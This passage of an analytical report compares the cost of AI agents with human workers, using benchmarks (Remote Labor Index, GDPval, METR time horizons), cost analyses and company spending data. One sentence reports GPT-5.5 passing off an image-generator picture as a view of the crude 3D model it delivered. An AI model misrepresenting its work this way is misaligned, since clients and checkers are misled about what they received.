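| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | November 2026 |

Some reports give Fable 5 a success rate of 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center's figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes in 240 projects.

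Better models explain only part of the increase, because the agents were also given more resources. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours per project, more than thirty professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out.

### What a project costs to run now

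All this costs much more than $2.34. The Center for AI Safety set a limit of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, high enough that most projects would finish without reaching it. The nearest figure for Fable 5.2 comes from a different set of tests, an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on that index. A freelance project therefore probably costs tens of dollars to attempt today, at least ten times as much as in 2025.

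That is still cheap enough to make an attempt worthwhile on many projects. If Fable 5.2 succeeds 41.3% of the time, trying it on a $200 project saves an average of $82.60 in freelance fees. A $26.54 run and one 11.4-minute check together cost about $41, so the firm gains about $41 on average. If the run costs $150 instead, the firm loses about $82. On a $1,000 project, the average saving is $413, so the firm gains even if the run costs $150.

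This assumes that agents succeed as often on large projects as on small ones. The evidence is mixed. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value, so its successes were mostly on cheaper ones. The Center later found that success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer, and may have risen slightly. This differs from METR's results on software and means that a firm can't simply give its short jobs to agents and its long ones to people.

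Automatic checking would lower the cost further, but it doesn't yet work well enough. The Center built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. After calibration on older models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects it accepted were below standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture from an image generator, which it presented as a view of the 3D model. To notice this, a checker has to open the 3D model, and agents are still poor at using that kind of software. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose an agent but not decide which work to send to clients.

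### How checking shrinks the saving in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval test estimates the cost of checking a model's work. For the 2025 paper *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's version with a person's, without knowing which was which.

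A task took a person 404 minutes on average and cost $361. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. But an expert needed 109 minutes, or $86, to review the result, and GPT-5's work was at least as good as the person's only 39% of the time. The total cost depends on what the firm does with the rest:

| Approach | Average cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the task | $361 | – |
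| GPT-5 does it and nobody checks | $0.76 | 99.8% |
| An expert checks once, and a person redoes bad work | $307 | 15% |
| An expert checks, and GPT-5 retries until the work is good | $222 | 38% |

With a weaker model, GPT-4o, the third approach cost 11% more than having a person do the work from the start. The last row is optimistic because it treats retries as independent. Both rows with a check also assume a perfect checker, so they leave out losses from bad work that reaches a client.

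Newer models score much higher. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professionals in 83% of comparisons. If computing and review still cost the same, a single attempt followed by a check now saves 59%. Even a perfect agent would save only 76%, because the review would still cost $86. Firms can save more only by reviewing faster or reviewing just a sample of the work. OpenAI also built an automatic grader for the test. According to the Center for AI Safety, it agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

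OpenAI's models score above 80% on GDPval, but GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, and its instructions are precise. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of design, video and 3D work, and Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. An accountant's office will therefore get results closer to those on GDPval, while an animation studio's will be closer to those on the Remote Labor Index.

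### Agents with an expert's help

Upwork tested how much agents improve when an expert comments on their work. Its study *UpBench*, published in November 2025, used more than 300 simple, well-defined jobs that clients had posted and paid for on Upwork's marketplace. Freelancers wrote the grading criteria, graded the agents' work and told the agents what to fix.

The agents completed more jobs after feedback. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64% of data science jobs alone and 93% after feedback. GPT-5 went from 30% to 50% on engineering and architecture jobs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 17% to 31% on sales and marketing jobs. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

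Upwork earns fees when clients hire freelancers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need them. The jobs were among the easier ones on its marketplace, which if anything favours the agents working alone. The expert's time matters more for a comparison of costs, because an expert has to grade the first attempt and give feedback. Twenty minutes per job would cost $26 at the professional rate. That is more than half the price of a $50 job, and it doesn't include checking the revised version. On a $400 job, it is a small expense for an increase from 64% to 93%.

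### The claim of 94% lower costs

Researchers at Harvard and Perplexity, an AI search company, report a much larger saving in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026). In their study, Perplexity's agent, Computer, cut the time for matched tasks from 269 minutes to 36, a reduction of 87%, and cut the cost by 94%. They compared it with people who had only Perplexity Search, a conversational assistant, and did the rest of the work themselves.

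The data came from Perplexity's own records of how customers use Search and Computer. The researchers paired sessions that began with nearly identical requests, one in each product, and treated each pair as the same task. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds.

The 269 minutes is an estimate, because Perplexity can see what its software does but not how long a customer then spends building the spreadsheet or writing the report. The researchers estimated the time for this manual work from the tools the agent had used, and compared the result with a language model's estimate and with interviews with 25 active users of Computer. They then added the cost of the models to the cost of human labour in each field. The cost probably fell by more than the time because much of the 36 minutes was the agent's running time, for which nobody earns a wage.

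The method favours agents on longer tasks. In Yang's own summary of the study, the agent's user goes from operating the software to supervising it, and spends their time setting goals, checking and asking for extensions. Someone with only a search assistant has to carry out every step, so the estimate of their time grows with each step the agent takes, while the time to state a goal hardly grows. If supervision takes ten minutes, the agent saves 83% of the time on a one-hour job and 98% on an eight-hour job. In practice, longer work also takes longer to check and may fail more often, so the real saving grows more slowly than this.

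Users who want different things can also make similar opening requests. Someone who types a question into Search may want only a quick answer, and may never have planned to do the four-hour project that Computer produced from the same words. In that case, the agent has done extra work without saving the user 233 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction 55% less often per request with Computer than with Search, which is encouraging, but they don't complain about errors they haven't noticed, such as invented numbers.

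Three of the four researchers work for Perplexity, as PPC Land noted in *Perplexity co authored the study that praises its own AI agents*. The study is good evidence that customers give agents longer and more complicated work than they give a search assistant. The 94% is an estimate of what agents could save if their work is usable. GDPval's 15% shows how much smaller the saving can be once an expert checks the work and a person redoes the failures.

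### Conversation, context and finding the bad results

The tests that compare finished work start from a good brief. For the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who had done the job supplied the brief and the files, and the researchers asked for anything missing. Someone had therefore worked out what the client wanted before the agents started, and the agents had instructions not to ask questions. A real client often starts with a vague idea, answers questions along the way and changes the request after seeing a draft.

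The index also leaves out most legal work, because the files contain private information, and projects that need contact with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. An agent could therefore score 100% on it and still be bad at the parts of a job that involve other people.

People also do useful things that their brief doesn't mention. Two out of three freelancers whom Wang and colleagues hired to design a company's web page made a version that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent made one for laptops only. Staff can predict what an employer will want even better than freelancers can, because they know things like which customer always disputes an invoice or why last year's report left out a subsidiary. A test that supplies everything needed for the task can't measure what that knowledge is worth, or what it would cost to write it down for an agent.

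Some features of the tests make people look better than they are. The Remote Labor Index uses the professional's version as the standard, so the professional succeeds by definition. Freelancers chose which past work to sell to the researchers, and they probably didn't offer projects that a client had rejected. A firm that hires a freelancer risks late or useless work, and that risk should be added to the price of human work.

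The tests probably also understate the cost of identifying bad results. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index could compare the agent's work with a professional's version of the same project, but a firm that has replaced the professional has no such version. The evaluators could also stop at the first fatal flaw, and such flaws were common in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as the work improves. If checking a $200 project takes an hour instead of 11.4 minutes, the $41 gain from trying Fable 5.2 becomes a loss of about $22.

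## Whether agents become dearer as tasks get longer

An agent that is cheap on a one-hour task could be expensive on a one-week task, because it takes more steps, re-reads more text and fails more often. Most of the evidence comes from METR, whose tests are largely software tasks.

### How long a task agents can complete

To find an agent's time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, gives the agent the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks and reports the human times at which an agent's predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. Because the horizon is measured in human time, it doesn't show how fast the agent works or how much it costs to run. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task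 in twenty minutes or take all night.

In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, at around 110 minutes, and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about three and a half working days, although *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest models at about a working week.

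The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's analysis treats the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be between 12 and 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. An earlier check by METR (2026) found that correcting for noise in the human times might instead lower the best models' horizons by about 30%.

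Doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute ones. Extending the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

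Agents do worse where judgment matters. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers train models by rewarding success, which is harder when nobody can define success or when it takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. The models are improving here too, as Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier. So far, METR has too few such tasks to fit a reliable trend.

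Everyday work may also differ from the test tasks. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who analysed data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, whereas extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. The 27-hour figure therefore probably overstates what an agent can do on an ordinary assignment.

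### Ord's estimate of the hourly cost

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) raised the possibility that developers may be getting agents to complete longer tasks by spending more and more on computing. If agents complete tasks three times as long each year, and the cost per task also triples, they remain equally good value compared with people. If the cost grows faster than the task length, the trend shows what agents can do regardless of cost, and firms will have to wait until they can afford to use them for those tasks.

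Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. METR told him that its total spending was no guide to this cost, because it lets models work at least until their performance stops improving, and often long after. He instead used a chart METR published with its tests of GPT-5. The chart plots the cost allowed for each task against the horizon a model reaches at that cost, with both axes logarithmic.

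If *C* is the cost, *T* the horizon and *r* the hourly rate, then *r* = *C*/*T*, and

log *T* = log *C* − log *r*.

Each hourly rate is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and lower rates lie further to the left. For each model, Ord found the lowest rate whose line touches the model's curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot. Past it, a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by less than 10%. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

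| | Cheapest hourly rate | Rates for longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its final plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | about $13, for 45-minute tasks | $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human software engineer | about $120 | about the same |

At o3's rate of $350 an hour, a 1.5-hour task costs $525, compared with $180 for an engineer, and o3 fails half the time. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord thought this was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

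Ord was cautious about the highest figures. METR had based its price estimates for OpenAI's newer models on the price of o1, an older and expensive model, so the true costs might be several times lower. At a quarter of the estimated price, o3 would cost about $88 an hour, less than the engineer. Some curves also jumped at the end because a model gave its answer only at the last moment. Ord had data on few models, and he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date, which would have tested his claim more directly.

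### Why a maximum budget inflates the hourly rate

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. For each leading model, it examined tasks the model had completed that were close in length to its time horizon. The median ratio of computing cost to human cost was about 3% for the latest models, and the ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Runs had become more expensive because the tasks were longer. If the ratio still holds at 27 hours, a task of that length would cost about $97 in computing, compared with $3,240 for an engineer at $120 an hour.

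The two results differ so much because of the figures Ord used in his division. METR ran each model once on every task, with a large budget. To draw the chart, it calculated the horizon at each possible cost, counting any run that had not finished within that cost as a failure. The cost on the chart is therefore the most that any one run may spend, not what a typical task costs.

The horizon depends on tasks of all lengths. A few successes on very long tasks raise the fitted curve and lengthen the horizon. These runs are usually the most expensive, and the maximum cost has to be high enough to include them. Ord's method then divides the cost of the long tasks by the length of a shorter one.

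Suppose an agent costs $3 per hour of human work on every task it completes. It completes nearly all one-hour tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and a few eight-hour tasks, and the fitted horizon is two hours. Each eight-hour success costs $24, so under a $6 limit it would count as a failure, and the horizon would be shorter than two hours. The chart therefore shows a two-hour horizon only at $24. Dividing $24 by two hours gives $12 an hour, four times the true rate. In general, if the horizon is *T* and the longest tasks that affect it have length *L*, the method multiplies the true rate by *L*/*T*.

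GPT-5's records fit this explanation. It completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon on the chart reached that range only with a limit of more than $10. Task length can't be the whole reason, though, because dividing the price of a four-hour task by a 1.6-hour horizon inflates the rate by a factor of only 2.5, while the reply found overestimates of 9 to 64 times the median. The rest presumably comes from differences in cost between tasks of similar length, since the limit has to cover an unusually expensive run. An error seven times larger for one model than another could easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

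Ord's figures still have some use as a warning about failures, because a firm doesn't know in advance which attempts will succeed, and a failing agent may spend its whole budget. When the reply included failed runs, the cost ratio rose for o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they didn't complete, but barely changed for most other models.

The reply also tested directly whether progress depends on high spending. It calculated an affordable horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost. A success that costs more than this cap counts as a failure. With a cap of 1/32, an agent may spend $3.75 for each hour that a $120-an-hour engineer would need. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with or without a cap, even at 1/32. If rising spending had driven the trend, the strictest cap should have slowed it considerably.

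This is better evidence than the chart, and it counts heavily against the claim that rising hourly costs explain the longer horizons. METR's review of ways to measure agents cites similar findings by McFadyen and others (2026), who attribute most of the gains between model generations to a wider range of tasks and greater reliability.

### What the 3% leaves out

The headline ratio covers only successful runs. If half of all attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, the firm pays for two attempts per success, and a ratio of 3% becomes 6%. Agents may also succeed on the tasks of a given length that are cheap for them, so the harder tasks could cost more even if an agent eventually completed them. The ratio stayed well below 1 at the length where models succeed 80% of the time, which suggests that this selection effect doesn't change the overall result.

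The computing costs are also estimates. For most runs, METR's data gave only the total number of tokens, without separating input from output, so the reply multiplied that total by the average of the input and output prices. For the 25-step GPT-5.5 run described earlier, this method gives about $54, but the actual bill would be $18, or $5.53 with caching. The reply compared its estimates with exact costs for a few of METR's tasks and found them reasonable. Ignoring the discount for repeated input would make agents look too expensive, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that their computing is cheap. But it could distort the trend if newer models re-read more text than older ones.

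A larger omission is human checking. Suppose an agent attempts a task at its 50% horizon, checking takes twelve minutes for each hour the task would take a person, and a person redoes the failures. The firm then pays 3% of the human cost for computing, 20% for checking and an average of 50% for redoing the work, or 73% in total, so it saves 27%. The token bill is therefore unlikely to stop a firm from using agents on these tasks, but the 3% cost ratio is a poor estimate of how much the firm will save.

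The reply also compares each model at its own horizon, but a firm at any one time has a particular model and tasks of many lengths. That model becomes more expensive as its tasks get longer, because it needs more attempts, even though each new generation of agents can handle longer tasks at about the same cost ratio.

### When the work has no natural end

Some tasks are finished once the result meets a standard. Others, such as a sales forecast or an advertising campaign, can always be done better, so the firm has to decide when further improvement is no longer worth the money.

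In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon to compare people and agents on problems of this kind. It is the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much improvement as a human would for the same money. Above that budget, a human is better value. Agents tend to make quick progress at first and then stall, while people keep finding improvements. An agent that did better than people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon.

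METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most successful contributors. They had spent about 142 hours on six improvements that together made training 9.8% faster, or around 14 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went into failed ideas. METR also asked a language model to estimate the work behind every improvement from the code and discussions, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour and which it rounded to $2,500. All the human work on the contest came to about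 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 and up to five days each to beat a training-time record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. The budget covered both the models and the processors for their experiments. Many apparent gains came from random variation in training times, so METR reran each promising solution more than forty times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. A human with $10,000 would be expected to achieve a 4% speedup.

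The maintainer of the contest's code called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one" of the batch. Other gains came from tricks that would work only for this exact target, such as stopping the training as soon as the model reached the required score. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Most of these changes were small adjustments to settings, which are less useful for training other models.

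A firm should stop paying an agent before its spending reaches the expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% gain for its first $500, another 0.2% for the next $2,000, and nothing after that. A human who charges $2,500 per 1% would match the total gain of 1.2% for $3,000, which is the expenditure horizon. The first gain saves the firm $2,000, but the second costs $2,000 when a human would deliver it for $500, so the firm does best to switch to a person after spending $500. This is one reason METR also defines a cost saving, the largest gap between what the agent spent and what a person would have charged for the same improvement.

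The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human productivity:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it may have underestimated the human effort, because the contributors drew on published research and on hundreds of hours of thinking and discussion that they didn't assign to any single improvement. If so, the headline figures understate the agents' value for money. The starting record also included some improvements made by AI, which left the agents fewer easy ones to find.

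The trial is also out of date. The newest models METR ran were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the trial leaves out the Claude Fable models and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 succeeds about five times as often as Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index, so its expenditure horizon may well be much higher than $3,300.

### How far the results conflict

The 3% cost ratio and the $3,300 horizon look hard to reconcile, partly because they come from different kinds of task. An agent that has met a fixed standard can stop, so it never reaches the point where more spending achieves little. In an improvement contest, an agent keeps spending until it runs out of money or ideas.

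The two can be compared on similar terms using METR's figures, if a gain of a given size is treated as a task with a pass mark. If a human charges $2,500 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 corresponds to a gain of 1.32%, or 22 hours of human work. The $120 horizon in the first row of the table means that, beyond $120, Opus 4.8 always achieved less than 1% per $1,000. Reaching 1.32% must therefore have cost it more than $1,320, which is more than 40% of the $3,300 a human would charge.

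That is still more than ten times the 3% in the reply to Ord, but the 3% covers only tokens, whereas experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Without the experiments, the lower limit falls to between 4% and 12%. METR gave the agents continuous access to 32 processors and believes the agents used them inefficiently. The human contributors mostly worked with one processor at a time, and two of them spent only $3,000–$4,000 each on computing for all their records. Tokens may therefore be a small part of the bill for a firm whose agents need expensive experiments or data, even before the firm pays anyone to check the work.

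A higher pass mark changes the result. A 4% gain would take a person about 64 hours and cost $10,000, and neither of the two best agents came close to it with the same budget. Running the agent again might not help, because it would probably find many of the same improvements. METR compares the agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches and soon runs out of fruit, however little each apple costs to pick.

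Ord's worry about rising costs is therefore better supported for open-ended improvement than for the pass-or-fail tasks from which he derived it. When tasks have a clear standard, a firm can try an agent with a low spending limit and give the tasks it fails to a person. On open-ended work, the firm can use an agent for the first, cheap improvements but needs to watch for when those run out.

Neither approach covers a person and an agent working together, which is how many firms would tackle such a problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a first attempt to measure this kind of joint work. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program for adjusting a language model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The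 pilot had no group working without AI, so it measures the benefit of a better model rather than of AI itself. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, enough to justify a considerably larger token bill.

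## What company payment records show

Payment records show whether firms buy less human work once they can buy AI agents' work, something no test can show. But they don't show what a firm got for its money, and in 2026 people drew opposite conclusions from them. One set of records seems to show AI doing freelancers' work for 3% of the price, while other bills seem to show AI costing more than the staff who use it.

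### Firms that cut freelancers and bought AI

Ramp, a US company, provides businesses with payment cards and bill-paying software, so it can see which suppliers they pay. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), Ramp's director of applied science, used these records to compare firms' quarterly payments to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, with their payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. The data cover the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The sample contains only firms that paid a marketplace in both of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

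The marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 made no marketplace payments three years later.

These totals don't show that AI replaced the freelancers. AI's share rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the AI spending can't have come from freelance budgets. Some firms would also have stopped hiring freelancers without AI, because their projects were finished.

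To isolate AI's effect, Stevens used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in a group affected by something with the change in a group that was not. Every firm could buy AI, so Stevens compared firms that had more to gain from it with firms that had less. The measure of exposure is the share of a firm's spending that went to freelancers in the second quarter of 2022, sorted into four groups. In simplified form, the model is

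share of spending = firm's usual level + change common to all firms that quarter + *δ* × exposure.

Stevens estimated *δ* separately for marketplaces and AI companies, then divided the AI estimate by the marketplace estimate. For each $1 less they spent on freelancers, the most exposed firms spent about $0.03 more on AI. In the next group the figure was $0.30, though that result was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure is between $0.03 and $0.30.

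The published numbers aren't quite consistent. By late 2025, AI's share had risen by 0.8 percentage points more at the most exposed firms than at the least exposed, and the marketplaces' share had fallen by 15 points more. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 5 cents on the dollar. The paper also describes the most exposed group both as the top quarter of firms and as firms that spent at least 75% of their money on freelancers, but firms that spent that much on freelancers would be very unusual. It also dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022 instead of 30 November, which doesn't affect the analysis because both dates fall in the same quarter.

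A bigger problem is that spending by the heaviest users of freelancers might have fallen most even without AI. A firm that spends heavily on freelancers in one quarter may be in the middle of a project, and its spending will drop when the project ends. The most exposed firms spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so their spending had started to fall about a year before ChatGPT's release. Stevens notes this decline but replies that the later drop was much larger and lasted.

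Growth can produce the same pattern. Suppose a firm spends $20,000 of its $100,000 budget on freelancers. Its budget then doubles, and it starts spending $1,000 on AI while still spending $20,000 on freelancers. The freelancers' share falls by 10 points and AI's rises by half a point, a ratio of 5 cents to the dollar, even though the firm hasn't cut its freelance spending. Growth can't explain the whole pattern, because total payments to marketplaces had begun to shrink by the third quarter of 2024. Freelance spending did fall, but how much of the fall AI caused is uncertain.

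### What the three cents leave out

Ramp's summary of the study, *AI's first substitution*, calls AI "dramatically cheaper" and puts the saving at roughly 25 times. The payments support that conclusion only if AI did the same work as the freelancers. Stevens could see payments, but not how much work firms got done, how good it was, or how much time their own staff spent on it.

A firm might stop paying freelancers $10,000 for articles and pay $300 for AI instead. If an employee spends 60 hours instructing the AI and editing its drafts, that time costs $4,686 at the professional rate of $78.10 an hour. The articles then cost the firm about half as much as before, rather than the 3% suggested by the two payments alone. If the firm also publishes fewer articles, that accounts for part of the remaining saving. The firm may also have hired a full-time writer, whose salary would not appear in either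 of the study's two categories.

Other gaps in the data affect the figure in both directions. Stevens left out Google and Microsoft because Ramp couldn't separate their AI products from the rest of what they sell. The data also miss some of the costs of running AI in-house, such as extra engineers. But some of the $300 probably pays for things the freelancers never did, in which case replacing them cost even less than it seems.

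Ramp has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product for managing token spending, as its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* mentions. It has also published findings unfavourable to AI companies, including slow take-up of their most expensive models. Its interest shows more in the confident summary than in the paper, which warns that firms' switching doesn't imply a fall in total demand for labour.

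Research using other data makes it plausible that AI is replacing some workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that AI has replaced a substantial amount of routine freelance work, but cautions that freelance marketplaces are a small part of the labour market and mostly exclude teamwork. A freelancer is also easier to replace than an employee, because the firm can stop posting jobs.

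*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork, found that some activities common in ChatGPT have gained share on Upwork. If AI were simply replacing freelancers, those activities would be shrinking. Job postings related to AI had fixed-price budgets about 52% larger than other postings in the same line of work. Both companies benefit if AI and freelancing grow together, but the finding is consistent with clients dropping small routine jobs and hiring people for larger ones.

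### Whether clients still pay for credentials

Clients who still hire people may choose them differently if AI lets cheap freelancers do good work. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) looked for this change in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, using Upwork records of 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang built a model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer wins from four kinds of information: their self-description, their education and work history, their reputation on Upwork, and their posted hourly rate. They calculated how much each kind contributes to the prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other three. They then compared fields of work by their exposure to AI, which is the share of tasks whose time a language model could cut by at least half without loss of quality. Photography scores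 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

After ChatGPT came out, the number of contracts in the most exposed fields fell by 7.0% relative to fields with no exposure. The combined contribution of description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Over the last four quarters of the data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

These figures are weak evidence that clients care less about credentials. The four contributions add up to the predicted number of contracts, so their total must fall when exposed fields lose work. If translators win fewer contracts, the word "translator" in a profile will predict fewer contracts, even if clients value a translator's degree as much as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the overall decline is mechanical and put more weight on the finding that price's contribution rose even as the total fell.

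Their direct comparison of contracts is more convincing. They split freelancers into halves by the strength of their profiles and, separately, by price. In the last four quarters, the stronger half's lead over the weaker half had shrunk by 10.3% more in the most exposed fields than in unexposed ones. On the same comparison, demand for the more expensive half fell by 7.9% relative to the cheaper half. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, this relative fall was only 3.2% and could have been due to chance.

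Clients in exposed fields seem to be moving towards cheaper people, but the shift became clear only recently. The price data are rough, because the rates were posted in March 2026 and 61% of the contracts were for a fixed price. The study also can't show whether individual clients changed their minds or a different set of clients now uses Upwork.

Using an agent saves less money when people charge less for the same work. In the earlier example of a $240 job, the firm with the better checker saves about $62 by using an agent. If a person would do the job for $200, the saving falls to $33.

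### Where the large AI bills come from

The opposite claim, that AI costs more than people, spread in the spring of 2026. It rests largely on three examples.

One is a team at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The source is one sentence in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), in which Bryan Catanzaro, the company's vice president of applied deep learning, said of the team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Axios gives no figures and doesn't say what the computing was for. A team that develops AI probably uses much of its computing to train and test models, which it would need to do even if no agent did any of its employees' work.

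Another is Uber, the ride-hailing company. In April 2026 The Information published an interward with its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, who said that Uber had already used up its AI budget for the year, mainly because of coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The article said this had taken "just a few months". Later reports changed the details. Fortune (2026) said it took four months, while Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) said Uber had used up its whole IT budget in a single quarter.

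Uber's spending cap is a better guide to how AI costs compare with pay than its overspent budget, which shows only that the company planned badly. The cap, introduced after the overspending, allowed each employee up to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer who used two tools to the limit would spend $36,000 a year on them, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package of Uber's US software engineers.

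The cap soon changed. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, August 2026) describes a shared allowance for all the coding tools that engineers use directly. Engineers get alerts as they approach the limit and can ask a manager for more.

The third example, $7,500 per employee per month, is rounded from a figure in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. Ramp ranked more than 70,000 US businesses by AI spending per employee and found that the top 1% spent $7,449. It has since updated the figure in *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* and, most recently, a November letter by its lead economist in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

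| AI spending per employee per month | Top 1% of firms | Top 10% | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July 2026 | $7,400, later revised to $7,976 | $650 | $11.95 |
| August 2026 | $7,205 | – | – |
| October 2026 | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

Ramp warns that the figure for the top 1% is volatile because it covers few firms. When Ramp first published the figure, it said that even these firms spent less than half an engineer's typical salary on AI per employee. That gap had narrowed by October. An average full-time employee in the US private sector costs roughly $9,000 a month in pay and benefits, and the top 1% now spend more than that on AI per employee, though their own staff probably earn much more than average.

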